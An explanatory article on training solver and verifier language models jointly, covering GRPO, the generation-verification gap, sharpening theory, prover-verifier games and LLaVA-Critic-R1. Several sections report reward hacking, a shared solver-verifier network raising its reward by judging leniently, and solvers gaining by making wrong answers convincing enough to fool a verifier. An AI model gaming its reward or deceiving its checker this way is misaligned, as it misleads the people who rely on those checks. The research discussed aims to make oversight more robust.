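# Co-evolution of solver and verifier models: can each train the other?

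## How a solver and a verifier can train each other

A solver is a language model that produces answers to problems, and a verifier is a model that judges those answers. In most current training, developers improve the solver by rewarding answers the verifier accepts, but leave the verifier unchanged. Co-evolution is the proposal to improve both in turn. A better verifier should reward the solver more accurately, and the improved solver should then give the verifier harder cases to learn from. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most use mathematics or programming, where answers are comparatively easy to check.

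Depending on the paper, the solver may also be called the policy, generator or player, and the verifier the critic, judge, reward model or referee. These names describe roles, and one network can play both.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 72 without remainder. The solver factorises 72 as 2³ × 3², multiplies the two exponents and answers 6. The verifier reads the problem and this answer, and responds that the factorisation is right, but each exponent in a divisor can also be zero, so the count is (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12 and the answer 6 is wrong. A simpler verifier would return only the verdict, or a score between 0 and 1. Either kind can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false positive rate, which matters a lot here because training rewards the solver for each wrong answer the verifier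 accepts.

### From a judgement to an update

In reinforcement learning nobody shows the solver a model solution. The solver samples answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm changes the solver's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Most of the loops discussed here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works in four steps:

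1. The solver samples a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A rule or a verifier gives each answer a reward, rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the rest.

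Suppose one of five answers to the divisor problem is right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean rises to 0.4 and the standard deviation to about 0.49. Both accepted answers then get an advantage of about +1.22, and the other three get about −0.82. The rest of the calculation handles the two accepted answers identically, and the update makes both more likely.

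If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. A problem that the solver never gets right thus gives no training signal if the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

GRPO also clips how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the solver. These measures limit the damage a wrong reward does in one step, but they do not correct the reward.

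### What goes wrong with a fixed verifier

A verifier learns from a collection of answers, usually those of an earlier or different solver. Reinforcement learning then moves the solver away from that collection and towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) recounts an early demonstration in Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score went up while the actual game score plummeted. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the task gets done no better, or worse.

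Even if the solver finds no loophole, a fixed verifier that cannot tell a good answer from a better one limits what the solver can learn. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this milder problem a "competence mismatch".

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, measured the effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 14,000 maths problems without an answer key, using one network for both roles. In a control run, they did not update the verifier. Its error rate rose above 0.35 as the solver changed, whereas under joint updates it fell to a negligible level. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong American school students, the solver answered 18.2% correctly after joint training and 9.8% with the static verifier. The untrained model had scored 7.8%, so most of the gain disappeared without verifier updates. However,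 because the roles share a network, the joint run also gave the solver extra practice in checking answers, which may account for part of the difference.

The obvious remedy is to keep the verifier up to date. *DeepSeekMath* does this in a modest way. Its developers suspected that an old reward model might not suffice for the current solver, so they retrained it on the solver's latest samples, mixed in 10% of older data, and then continued training the solver. Most of the gain came in the first of two iterations. *RL Tango* (2025) goes further and trains both models by reinforcement learning, alternating between a few steps for the solver and a few for the verifier.

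### Earlier work on critics

The idea is older than GRPO and came out of AI safety research. People cannot easily evaluate a long technical output, so Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. A user first trains an agent on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which can help with a third. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the bare answer is no easier than giving it, but argue that it holds if the user also demands an explanation.

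The 2018 proposal anticipated the present experiments by suggesting that the agents might share parameters and that training them jointly might work better than training them in sequence, since each would then learn on the right distribution of cases. It left open whether one agent's errors would grow or die out in the next.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single model to summarise texts and criticise summaries by having it imitate human examples (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Human labelers found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own output, even though that output was harder to criticise. But the team found no clear trend of models' ability to write critiques catching up with their ability to tell good answers from flawed ones. A model may therefore detect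 a flaw that its written critique leaves out.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to review computer code, using reinforcement learning from human ratings instead of imitation. Much of the training data came from contractors who planted subtle bugs in model-written programs and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team updated that critic twice during data collection, so people supplied the increasingly hard cases that the solver would supply in a co-evolution loop. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also invented bugs more often than people did.

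Neither OpenAI study had a solver and a verifier train each other. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better bug-finding would lead to better code-writing models, because testing this directly was too expensive. They described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

### Three routes between the roles

A solver in one of these loops can improve through the reward, the training examples or any weights it shares with the verifier. Papers often credit the improvement to "co-evolution" as a whole, but these routes have different requirements and fail in different ways.

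The verifier helps train the solver by supplying part of its reward. In *RL Tango*, the verifier marks each of a solution's K steps correct or incorrect, for a reward of +1/K or −1/K. A four-step solution with one step marked incorrect gets three rewards of +0.25 and one of −0.25. The training algorithm combines these with the usual 0-or-1 reward for the final answer. To the extent that the step marks are accurate, they can separate a nearly right attempt from a hopeless one even when every final answer in the group is wrong. GRPO with only right-or-wrong rewards gives no training signal in that case.

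Training examples mostly go from the solver to the verifier. The verifier can practise on every answer the solver writes, and current answers appear to be more useful than old ones. *V1* (2026) compares two training runs on programming problems. In one, the model learned to verify solutions it had just sampled; in the other, it learned from eight solutions per problem that the base model had written before training began. The model trained on fresh samples did better on every benchmark when both used the same amount of computation at test time. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) gets its examples with almost no extra work by reusing answers that ordinary training scores against the key and then discards. It turns them into exercises in judging whether an answer is right, choosing the better of two answers, and repairing a wrong answer.

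If one network is both solver and verifier, the roles can affect each other without any message passing between them, because an update that improves the network's judging also changes its solving, for better or worse. Liu and colleagues ran relevant controls on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that initially averaged 49.1 over seven mathematical benchmarks. Training on solving alone raised the average to 55.2, and training on judging alone raised it to 53.7, about three quarters of that gain. Training on both raised it to 56.5. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is another example, a vision-language model that its developers trained to judge and then tested as a solver.

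With a separate, fixed verifier, the solver can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that when one network is both solver and verifier, it can also raise its reward by judging more leniently. The reward then rises while the answers get worse.

### Where the truth comes from

None of the three routes creates information about which answers are correct. Either an outside source supplies it, or the models train on their own estimates of correctness.

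The most common source of training signal is an answer key. RL Tango uses one to reward the solver for a correct final answer and the verifier for a correct final verdict. The key is exact, but it covers only final results, so a solver can be rewarded for faulty reasoning. For example, a solver counting the divisors of 72 = 2³ × 3² might multiply the exponents to get 6, then double the result "because divisors come in pairs". Its answer of 12 matches the key, but the same rule gives 4 divisors for the number 12, which has 6. RL Tango leaves the judging of steps to the verifier and trains it without step labels.

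Labels can also come from running a program against tests or running a simulation. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model writes small physical worlds, the simulator computes what happens in them, and the outcome becomes the label for the solver's question. That system pairs the solver with a proposer of problems and has no trained verifier, but the same kind of label could help train one. Such labels are only as good as the code behind them, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

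For essays, advice or long proofs, there may be nothing to run and no answer key, so developers use expert or preference labels. Lu and colleagues have their model score several responses, then reward it by how well its order matches a ranking from preference data, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. These labels can contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are incorrect in PRM800K, a widely used set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators. Planting a bug, as CriticGPT's contractors did, avoids part of this problem because whoever inserted the bug knows where it is.

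Some loops train without an external source of correct answers. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the solver answers each problem many times. After the verifier filters out suspicious cases, the most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, which both roles train on as if it were the correct answer. If most of the solver's answers to how many divisors 72 has are 6, and the filter misses the error, the solver learns to answer 6 and the verifier learns to reject the correct answer, 12.

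Training loops often mix sources of feedback. *Sci-CoE* (2026) starts with a small amount of supervision and drops it in a later stage. URPO puts problems with answer keys, preference rankings and open-ended tasks that the model scores itself in the same training batch. An average gain from a mixed loop does not show which source produced it.

### Three meanings of convergence

Reports often call such loops stable or convergent. In the weakest sense, this means that training stops changing the models. Under GRPO, that happens as soon as the rewards within every group are equal, even if the models perform badly. *RL Tango* describes a case where the solver was mostly wrong early in training, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything. The paper calls this state trivial but locally stable. The remedy was to give extra weight to the rare correct solutions.

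A stronger claim is that the loop settles at a higher accuracy than it started with. Testing this requires problems with known answers, even if training used none. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on plain majority votes, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 7.8% to 3.3%. Their own method improved the solver's accuracy, even though its pseudo-labels levelled off at about 70% correct.

The strongest meaning is that further rounds bring the answers ever closer to the correct ones. This requires even the mistakes on which solver and verifier agree to disappear eventually, and there is reason to doubt that reward alone removes them. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer among many samples but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The solver more often gave answers it could already find, but did not find new ones. Li and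 colleagues raised the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts on AIME 2025 from 31.6% to 47.0% with a method that explicitly rewards variety in the length of correct solutions. So the limit is not absolute, but a loop that only selects among the solver's existing answers can gain no more than the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement from letting the verifier choose among the solver's samples.

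## What mathematical models say about gains and limits

To put a number on the generation-verification gap, suppose that a solver f answers problems x from some task, and that a utility function u(x, y) scores each answer y, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solver's average score is J(f). A verifier g has no access to u and can only estimate it, and û_g(x, y) is that estimate. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, convert the estimate into a weight w, multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The gap is the resulting gain in average score:

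gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted solver. If accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0, reweighting means discarding the rejected answers.

When answers to a problem are either right or wrong, three numbers determine the gap. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b its false positive rate. An accepted answer is then right with probability pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), and subtracting p gives

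gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so when p is strictly between 0 and 1, the sign of the gap depends only on a − b. The gap is positive if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, zero if it accepts both equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. It is also zero when p is 0 or 1, however good the verifier is, because the answers are then all wrong or all right.

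The solver still has to learn from the selection. If training reproduces the score of the reweighted answers to within an error ε, Song and colleagues' bound for one round is

J(new solver) − J(old solver) ≥ gap − ε

Under the same condition, the gain cannot exceed gap + ε, so any larger gain must have another source. In Song and colleagues' runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, two models gained more than the gap in the first round because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

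### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 21 base models (models without instruction training) on GSM8K, with each model judging its own answers. Qwen-1.5 7B started at 53.2% and gained up to 7.4 points from selection. The 14B model of the same family started at 63.9% and lost 5.6 points when the team kept the answers the model rated most likely to be correct. It gained 1.8 points when it reasoned briefly before giving a verdict. The gap therefore depends on the judging method as well as the model.

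The team concludes that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, but the results are mixed. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.8 points when it kept answers with at least a 70% probability of being correct, but lost 6.6 points when the cut-off was 80%. The relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the distance to a perfect score, shows a clearer trend. With one method, in which the model reasons before giving a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose from about zero in the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% in the largest.

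When the solver and verifier were different models, larger verifiers had a larger gap with the same solver. The gap shrank as the solver got larger and the verifier stayed the same, presumably because a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to detect. If the same holds when a single solver improves during training, the verifier has to improve to keep the gap from shrinking.

A particular model can be unable to check solutions that are easy to check in principle. This limits the argument, often used to justify self-training, that checking is easier than solving. Sudoku is a textbook case of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, yet most of the models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions to 4 × 4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B was an exception and went from 8.8% to 25.8%.

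On trivia, models of every size showed almost no gap. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41.5% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, and selection raised that by less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model either has the relevant fact or does not.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that explanation. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. Enough training usually closed this gap, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When the team changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new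 answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different candidates. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could distinguish the right answer from a plausible wrong one supplied by someone else. Song and colleagues had the model choose among its own answers. If a model can recognise the right cure but never generates it, p is zero and self-selection gains nothing, even with a flawless verifier. This gap between recognising and generating facts could help a loop that gets its candidates from elsewhere.

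### A toy loop

In a hypothetical example, a solver writes 100 answers to a problem and 40 are right. The verifier accepts 80% of the right answers (32) and 40% of the wrong ones (24), so 57% of the 56 accepted answers are right. If training worked perfectly, the solver would then give only answers like the accepted ones, in the same proportions, and its accuracy would rise from 40% to 57%.

If the verifier is deterministic and nobody retrains it, a second round achieves nothing. The verifier accepts everything the solver now writes, so a and b are both 1 and the gap is zero, although 43% of the answers are wrong.

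What happens with a retrained verifier depends on how well it judges the new answers:

| Verifier after round one | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Accepts 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers in every round | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Accepts 80% of right answers, but 60% and then 80% of wrong ones | 40% | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, where a is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and b is the share of wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the odds double each round, from 40:60 to 80:60, 160:60 and 320:60. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, the odds grow by only a third per round. If the verifier started at 80% and 40% but, after retraining, accepted 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones in round two, accuracy would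 fall from 57% to 50%.

To regain its old rates, the verifier has to distinguish right and wrong answers that its predecessor could not tell apart, which requires information the predecessor lacked or did not use. An answer key can supply that information, but the old verdicts cannot, because they label every surviving wrong answer as right. A verifier whose errors were random and independent would be an exception, since judging the same answer again would catch some of them, but developers could then get much of the same benefit in round one by collecting several verdicts on each answer.

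Song and colleagues ran a real loop of this kind on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. In each round, the current model judged its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The verifier changed between rounds because it was the same network as the solver, but it was not trained to judge better.

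The 7B model's answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem was right fell. This decline disappeared when the team replaced the model's own verdicts with an answer key, and returned when they used the stronger but fallible 72B model as a fixed verifier. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to questions on which the verifier approves a wrong answer and the solver learns to repeat it.

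### Sharpening

A model can gain from its own judgements even though no information enters from outside. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by proposing that the model already contains better answers than it usually gives, which are hard to compute. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case. Self-training moves part of that search into the weights. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on the answers it already scores highly.

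Most of their theory uses the simplest possible rating, the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the complete answer. If reinforcement learning maximises this rating, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 1 the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. With β = 0.25 the exponent is 5, and they become 92%, 7% and 1%. The same training at β = 0.25 therefore nearly doubles accuracy if the first answer is right, but cuts it from 30% to 7% if the second is right.

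Repeating the exercise with the new model as judge does not help, since it only raises the same probabilities to a higher power and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. In this idealised version, updating the verifier makes the loop reach the same result faster.

The formal definition has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of problems, it gives the original model's top-rated answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition does not require that answer to be correct, and correctness enters only through the separate hypothesis that highly rated answers tend to be right.

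How much sampling this takes depends on coverage, which is the average of 1/π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability that the original model gives its own top-rated answer y* to problem x. If that probability is 1/100 on every problem, the coverage coefficient is C = 100, and the answer turns up about once in 100 samples. If it is 1/2 on half the problems and 1/1,000 on the other half, C is 501, so the hard half accounts for nearly all of the cost. For a worst-case class of models Π, Huang and colleagues prove that any method restricted to sampling answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples of at least the order of

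C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

when δ is just under one half. Sampling many answers, keeping the top-rated one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this bound. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof requires extra structure in the class of models and a clear margin between the best answer and the next. Exploration of this kind finds the model's favourite answer sooner. It has no bearing on whether the favourite is right.

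Experiments give the hypothesis some support. Huang and colleagues found that right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones on every combination of model and task they examined. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples beat ordinary word-by-word decoding for every model on at least one task. But on some tasks accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. GPT-3.5 did worse on GSM8K because short answers, which leave out the reasoning, have higher probabilities.

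Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy, relative to its starting level, by 19% on the competition problems in the MATH dataset and by 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the gains from self-training in general, since the team trained only on combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

### The solver-verifier gap model

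Sharpening describes where self-training ends up but not the path there. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, wrote equations for that path and fitted them to training runs.

The two main quantities measure uncertainty. For the solver uncertainty S, the model writes one answer to each problem, and S is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, averaged over problems. For the verifier uncertainty V, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, scores them all, discards those with low scores and keeps the remaining one with the least uncertainty per token. V is the same average, computed on these selected answers. It therefore measures how probable the model finds the answers it selects, not how sure it is of its verdicts.

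The difference G = S − V is the gap, and the model assumes that it drives both quantities down:

dS/dt = −αE, dV/dt = −βE, with E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time in epochs (passes through the training problems), and E is a driving force that Sun and colleagues compare to potential energy in physics. They assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). With G₀ as the initial gap, the solution is

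G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, towards b/k, which need not be zero. Solver uncertainty follows a curve of the same shape from its initial value S₀ down to

S∞ = S₀ − α(G₀ − b/k) / (α − β)

Suppose, for illustration, that S₀ = 1, V₀ = 0.6, α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The gap starts at 0.4 and halves about every 3.5 epochs, and both uncertainties approach 0.4. If V stayed fixed (β = 0), solver uncertainty would fall only to 0.6. With β back at 0.1 and b raised to 0.1, training would stall with a gap of 0.1 and solver uncertainty at 0.55.

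The solver gets further when V also moves than when β = 0, but this does not establish that co-evolution helps. Both quantities come from one network, and V can fall because the network's answers have become more uniform, even if it has not become better at judging them. The equations also fail if V moves almost as fast as S. With β = 0.2 and b = 0, the predicted limit in the example is −0.2, which is impossible because the negative logarithm of a probability cannot be less than zero.

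Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten epochs, mainly on GSM8K and MATH. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, and they report similarly strong fits for the other three models. This is good evidence that the process levels off but weaker evidence for the mechanism, since many processes that slow down smoothly would fit an exponential about as well. The published fits also use the whole run, and estimating the limit from the first few epochs, as they propose, would be a harder test.

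Truth can enter this model through external data, which the equations treat as a one-off reduction in V. Sun and colleagues derive that the total amount of such data matters but its timing does not. To reach this result they assume that the effects of different epochs are small enough to add up in any order, so the conclusion is partly built in. In the experiment, the stronger model DeepSeek-V3 supplied answers in the first epoch, evenly throughout, or in the eighth epoch. The table shows accuracy on the training problems:

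| Model and dataset | No external data | First epoch | Evenly | Eighth epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 49.2% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

The timing of the external data made little difference in most cases. But for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, early data improved the score by 2.2 points more than late data did, which is a large difference given that the average benefit was 3.4 points. The external data was also not guaranteed to be correct, since DeepSeek-V3 itself solved only 60% of the MATH problems.

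The most important limitation is that S and V measure certainty rather than accuracy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero uncertainty, so its training would count as a complete success under the equations. Convergence therefore means only that the answers have stopped changing. Sun and colleagues defend the measure by showing that uncertainty and accuracy moved in opposite directions in most of their runs, with correlations usually stronger than −0.8. But two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if one is a poor guide to the other. Phi-3.5-mini on MATH showed no clear correlation (about 0.17). In some MATH runs with Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini, accuracy and uncertainty fell together after several epochs, probably because the selected answers were confident and wrong.

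### When the solver gains by misleading the verifier

The models so far leave out strategy. A solver rewarded for acceptance can also gain by making wrong answers more convincing, and the verifier may adapt. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this situation as a game. The prover, which corresponds to the solver, sends the verifier one message about a yes-or-no question. The verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly, and the prover's loss is low when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct.

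A verifier that can divide but cannot search for factors can still check a prover's claim that a number is composite. For 91, the prover can send 7, and the verifier can confirm that 7 divides 91. No message will pass the check for 97, because it is prime. This protocol has the two properties that Anil and colleagues want. It is complete, because a suitable prover can always show that a composite number is composite, and it is sound, because no prover can get a prime accepted as composite.

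Whether training can be expected to reach such a protocol depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier first commits to checking the division, the prover can do no better than to send real factors where they exist. The verifier then makes no errors and has no reason to change. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this verifier-first game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the verifier chooses its strategy before it sees the question.

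The opposite order, in which the prover commits first, fails. The verifier will exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. Suppose half the numbers are composite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best policy is to say yes with probability 0.5, and the prover's average loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to say yes with probability 0.8 in half the cases and 0.2 in the other half, the prover's average loss rises to (0.22 + 1.61)/2 ≈ 0.92.

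If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, both good and useless protocols can be equilibria. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise, neither can gain by changing alone. Anil and colleagues also rule out any order in which the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, because it could then learn to always answer "yes" for 91 without learning to check anything. Of the eight possible orders, three have good protocols among their equilibria, and only the two in which the verifier moves first guarantee them.

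In tests on two algorithmic tasks, verifiers trained in this game remained reliable even when researchers froze them and optimised the messages directly to deceive them, while verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to fool. Later experiments apply the game to language models.

Two features limit what this result implies for co-evolution. First, the verifier's loss uses the correct answer to every training question, so the game assumes an outside source of truth. Second, the verifier leads, which means it chooses its strategy in view of the solver's best possible response. When the two models take turns, as in *RL Tango*, the verifier gets a few updates at a time and responds only to what the solver has done so far. Training the solver for longer against each version of the verifier, and then training the verifier on the wrong solutions it accepted, would presumably come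 closer to the verifier-first game.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

The formulas assume that the training step reweights every possible answer, but real training uses only a sample of them. If a solver gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it less than 2% of the time, and even the best verifier cannot reward an answer the solver hasn't sampled. Rare right answers can therefore disappear even if the verifier would have accepted them.

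A positive average gap can also coexist with permanent losses on individual problems. Suppose the solver gets each of ten problems right 40% of the time. The verifier scores the right answer highest on seven of them and a particular wrong answer highest on the other three. Complete sharpening raises average accuracy from 40% to 70%, but the solver now always gives the wrong answer on those three problems, where 16 attempts would previously have almost always included a right one. The loss of variety in Song and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern.

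Constant coefficients are another simplifying assumption. The toy loop treats the acceptance rates as given, and Sun and colleagues keep α and β fixed throughout a run, but the solver's updates change the answers the verifier has to judge. Li and colleagues found that a static verifier's error rate rose as the solver trained, which is a counterexample to fixed acceptance rates.

The game-theoretic guarantee rests on even stronger assumptions. It requires that training could produce a complete and sound verifier. Such a verifier clearly exists for divisibility, but there may be none for an essay or a long proof in ordinary language. The guarantee also assumes that the prover finds its best response. An actual solver may not have found the argument that would fool the current verifier, so a verifier can look sound for many rounds and fail once the solver becomes more capable.

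## Training a critic and testing it as a solver: LLaVA-Critic-R1

If a solver and a verifier share weights, training the network to judge may be enough to make it a better solver. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They trained it only to judge other models' answers, then had it answer questions itself.

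The exercises came from *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), an earlier project by an overlapping team. It introduced 113,000 exercises in evaluating answers about images, along with open models that had learned from them by imitation. About 73,000 exercises ask for a score for one answer, and 40,000 ask which of two answers is better. Practicing either task improved the other, though scoring helped comparison more than comparison helped scoring. The largest *LLaVA-Critic* model ranked other models in nearly the same order as GPT-4o, with a Kendall's tau of 0.933 (1 means identical order), compared with 0.802 for the model it started from. This measures agreement with GPT-4o, which can be wrong.

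### Preference labels as right answers

Wang and colleagues kept the 40,000 comparisons but removed GPT's explanations and the five criteria behind them, because they wanted the model to develop its own way of judging. Each training example consisted of an image, a question, two answers from different models, and a label from human or GPT annotators marking the better answer or a tie.

Suppose the image shows a street and the question is what is parked outside the bakery. One answer is "a red van" and the other is "a red van and a bicycle", but there is no bicycle. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives the number of the better answer. Its reward is

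r = 0.9 × preference + 0.1 × format

The preference term is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The format term is 1 if the model marks off its reasoning and verdict as required. A correctly formatted response therefore earns 1 for the right verdict and 0.1 for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on this reward with GRPO. Once every response in a group has the right format, the advantages depend only on the preference term.

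The study trained the critic in a single pass, using answers written by other models and labels from outside sources. The improved solver's answers were not fed back into the critic's training, so this is not a co-evolution loop. The study can show whether practice in judging carries over to solving, but not whether repeated rounds would bring further gains.

### The size of the gain

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 57.38, up from 54.28 for the base model, which is a gain of 3.1 points, or 5.7% in relative terms. They refer to 26 benchmarks, but the average covers 24 because some of the models in the comparison could not do the two computer-use tests.

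Two of the 24 benchmarks test judging, which the model practised, but leaving them out makes little difference. On the other 22, the average score rose from 53.4 for the base model to 56.4 after critic training. The model improved on 21 of the 22, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The gains were uneven. The score on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems with diagrams, rose from 22.1 to 30.6, while the score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 80.7 to 80.9.

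ThinkLite-VL-7B starts from the same base model, but its developers trained it to solve problems with known answers. It averages 56.7 on the 22 solving benchmarks, so training on judging produced about nine tenths of the improvement that training on solving did. Liu and colleagues found a ratio of about three quarters when they trained the same base model on judging alone. The comparison with ThinkLite is weak evidence of which kind of training is more efficient, because the two models trained on different questions and ThinkLite had more of them (70,000 against 40,000).

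The gain was smaller for models that had already learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues gave the same critic training to two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger model, and the models' overall averages rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points. The judging benchmarks do inflate the result here, accounting for about two fifths of each gain. Solving improved by only about 0.9 and 1.1 points.

### What carried over

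The required format makes the model reason before it answers, and that alone could improve its scores. Wang and colleagues checked this with two controls. In the first, they prompted the untrained model to think before answering. In the second, they ran the reinforcement learning but rewarded the model only for following the format, so it learned nothing about which answers were better.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Overall | General image questions | Image reasoning | Charts | Video | Judging |
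|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 54.28 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 73.3 | 46.3 | 61.3 |
| Thinking prompt only | 54.37 | 57.4 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 49.3 | 62.0 |
| Trained on format only | 54.72 | 57.4 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| Full critic training | 57.38 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 68.1 |

The prompt and the format training together account for 0.4 points of the 3.1-point average gain, but their effect varied by task. On image reasoning and video, learning to think first produced about half of the gain. On general image questions and charts, it lowered scores slightly, and only full critic training raised them above the original model's.

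Wang and colleagues conclude that critic training improves the model's habit of reasoning in steps and its perception of images. The gain in perception is plausible because many of the exercises depend on details such as the missing bicycle. To choose between the two answers, the model has to look for a bicycle in the image, and the same skill helps it answer questions.

A later benchmark, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), offers some independent evidence for this, although its team overlaps with Wang's. Human annotators compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and the benchmark tests whether models reproduce their judgements. One criterion was visual grounding, meaning how well an answer refers to what is in the image. On this criterion, LLaVA-Critic-R1 agreed with the annotators 57.6% of the time on open-ended questions and 53.1% on reasoning problems, compared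 with 51.7% and 46.9% for its base model.

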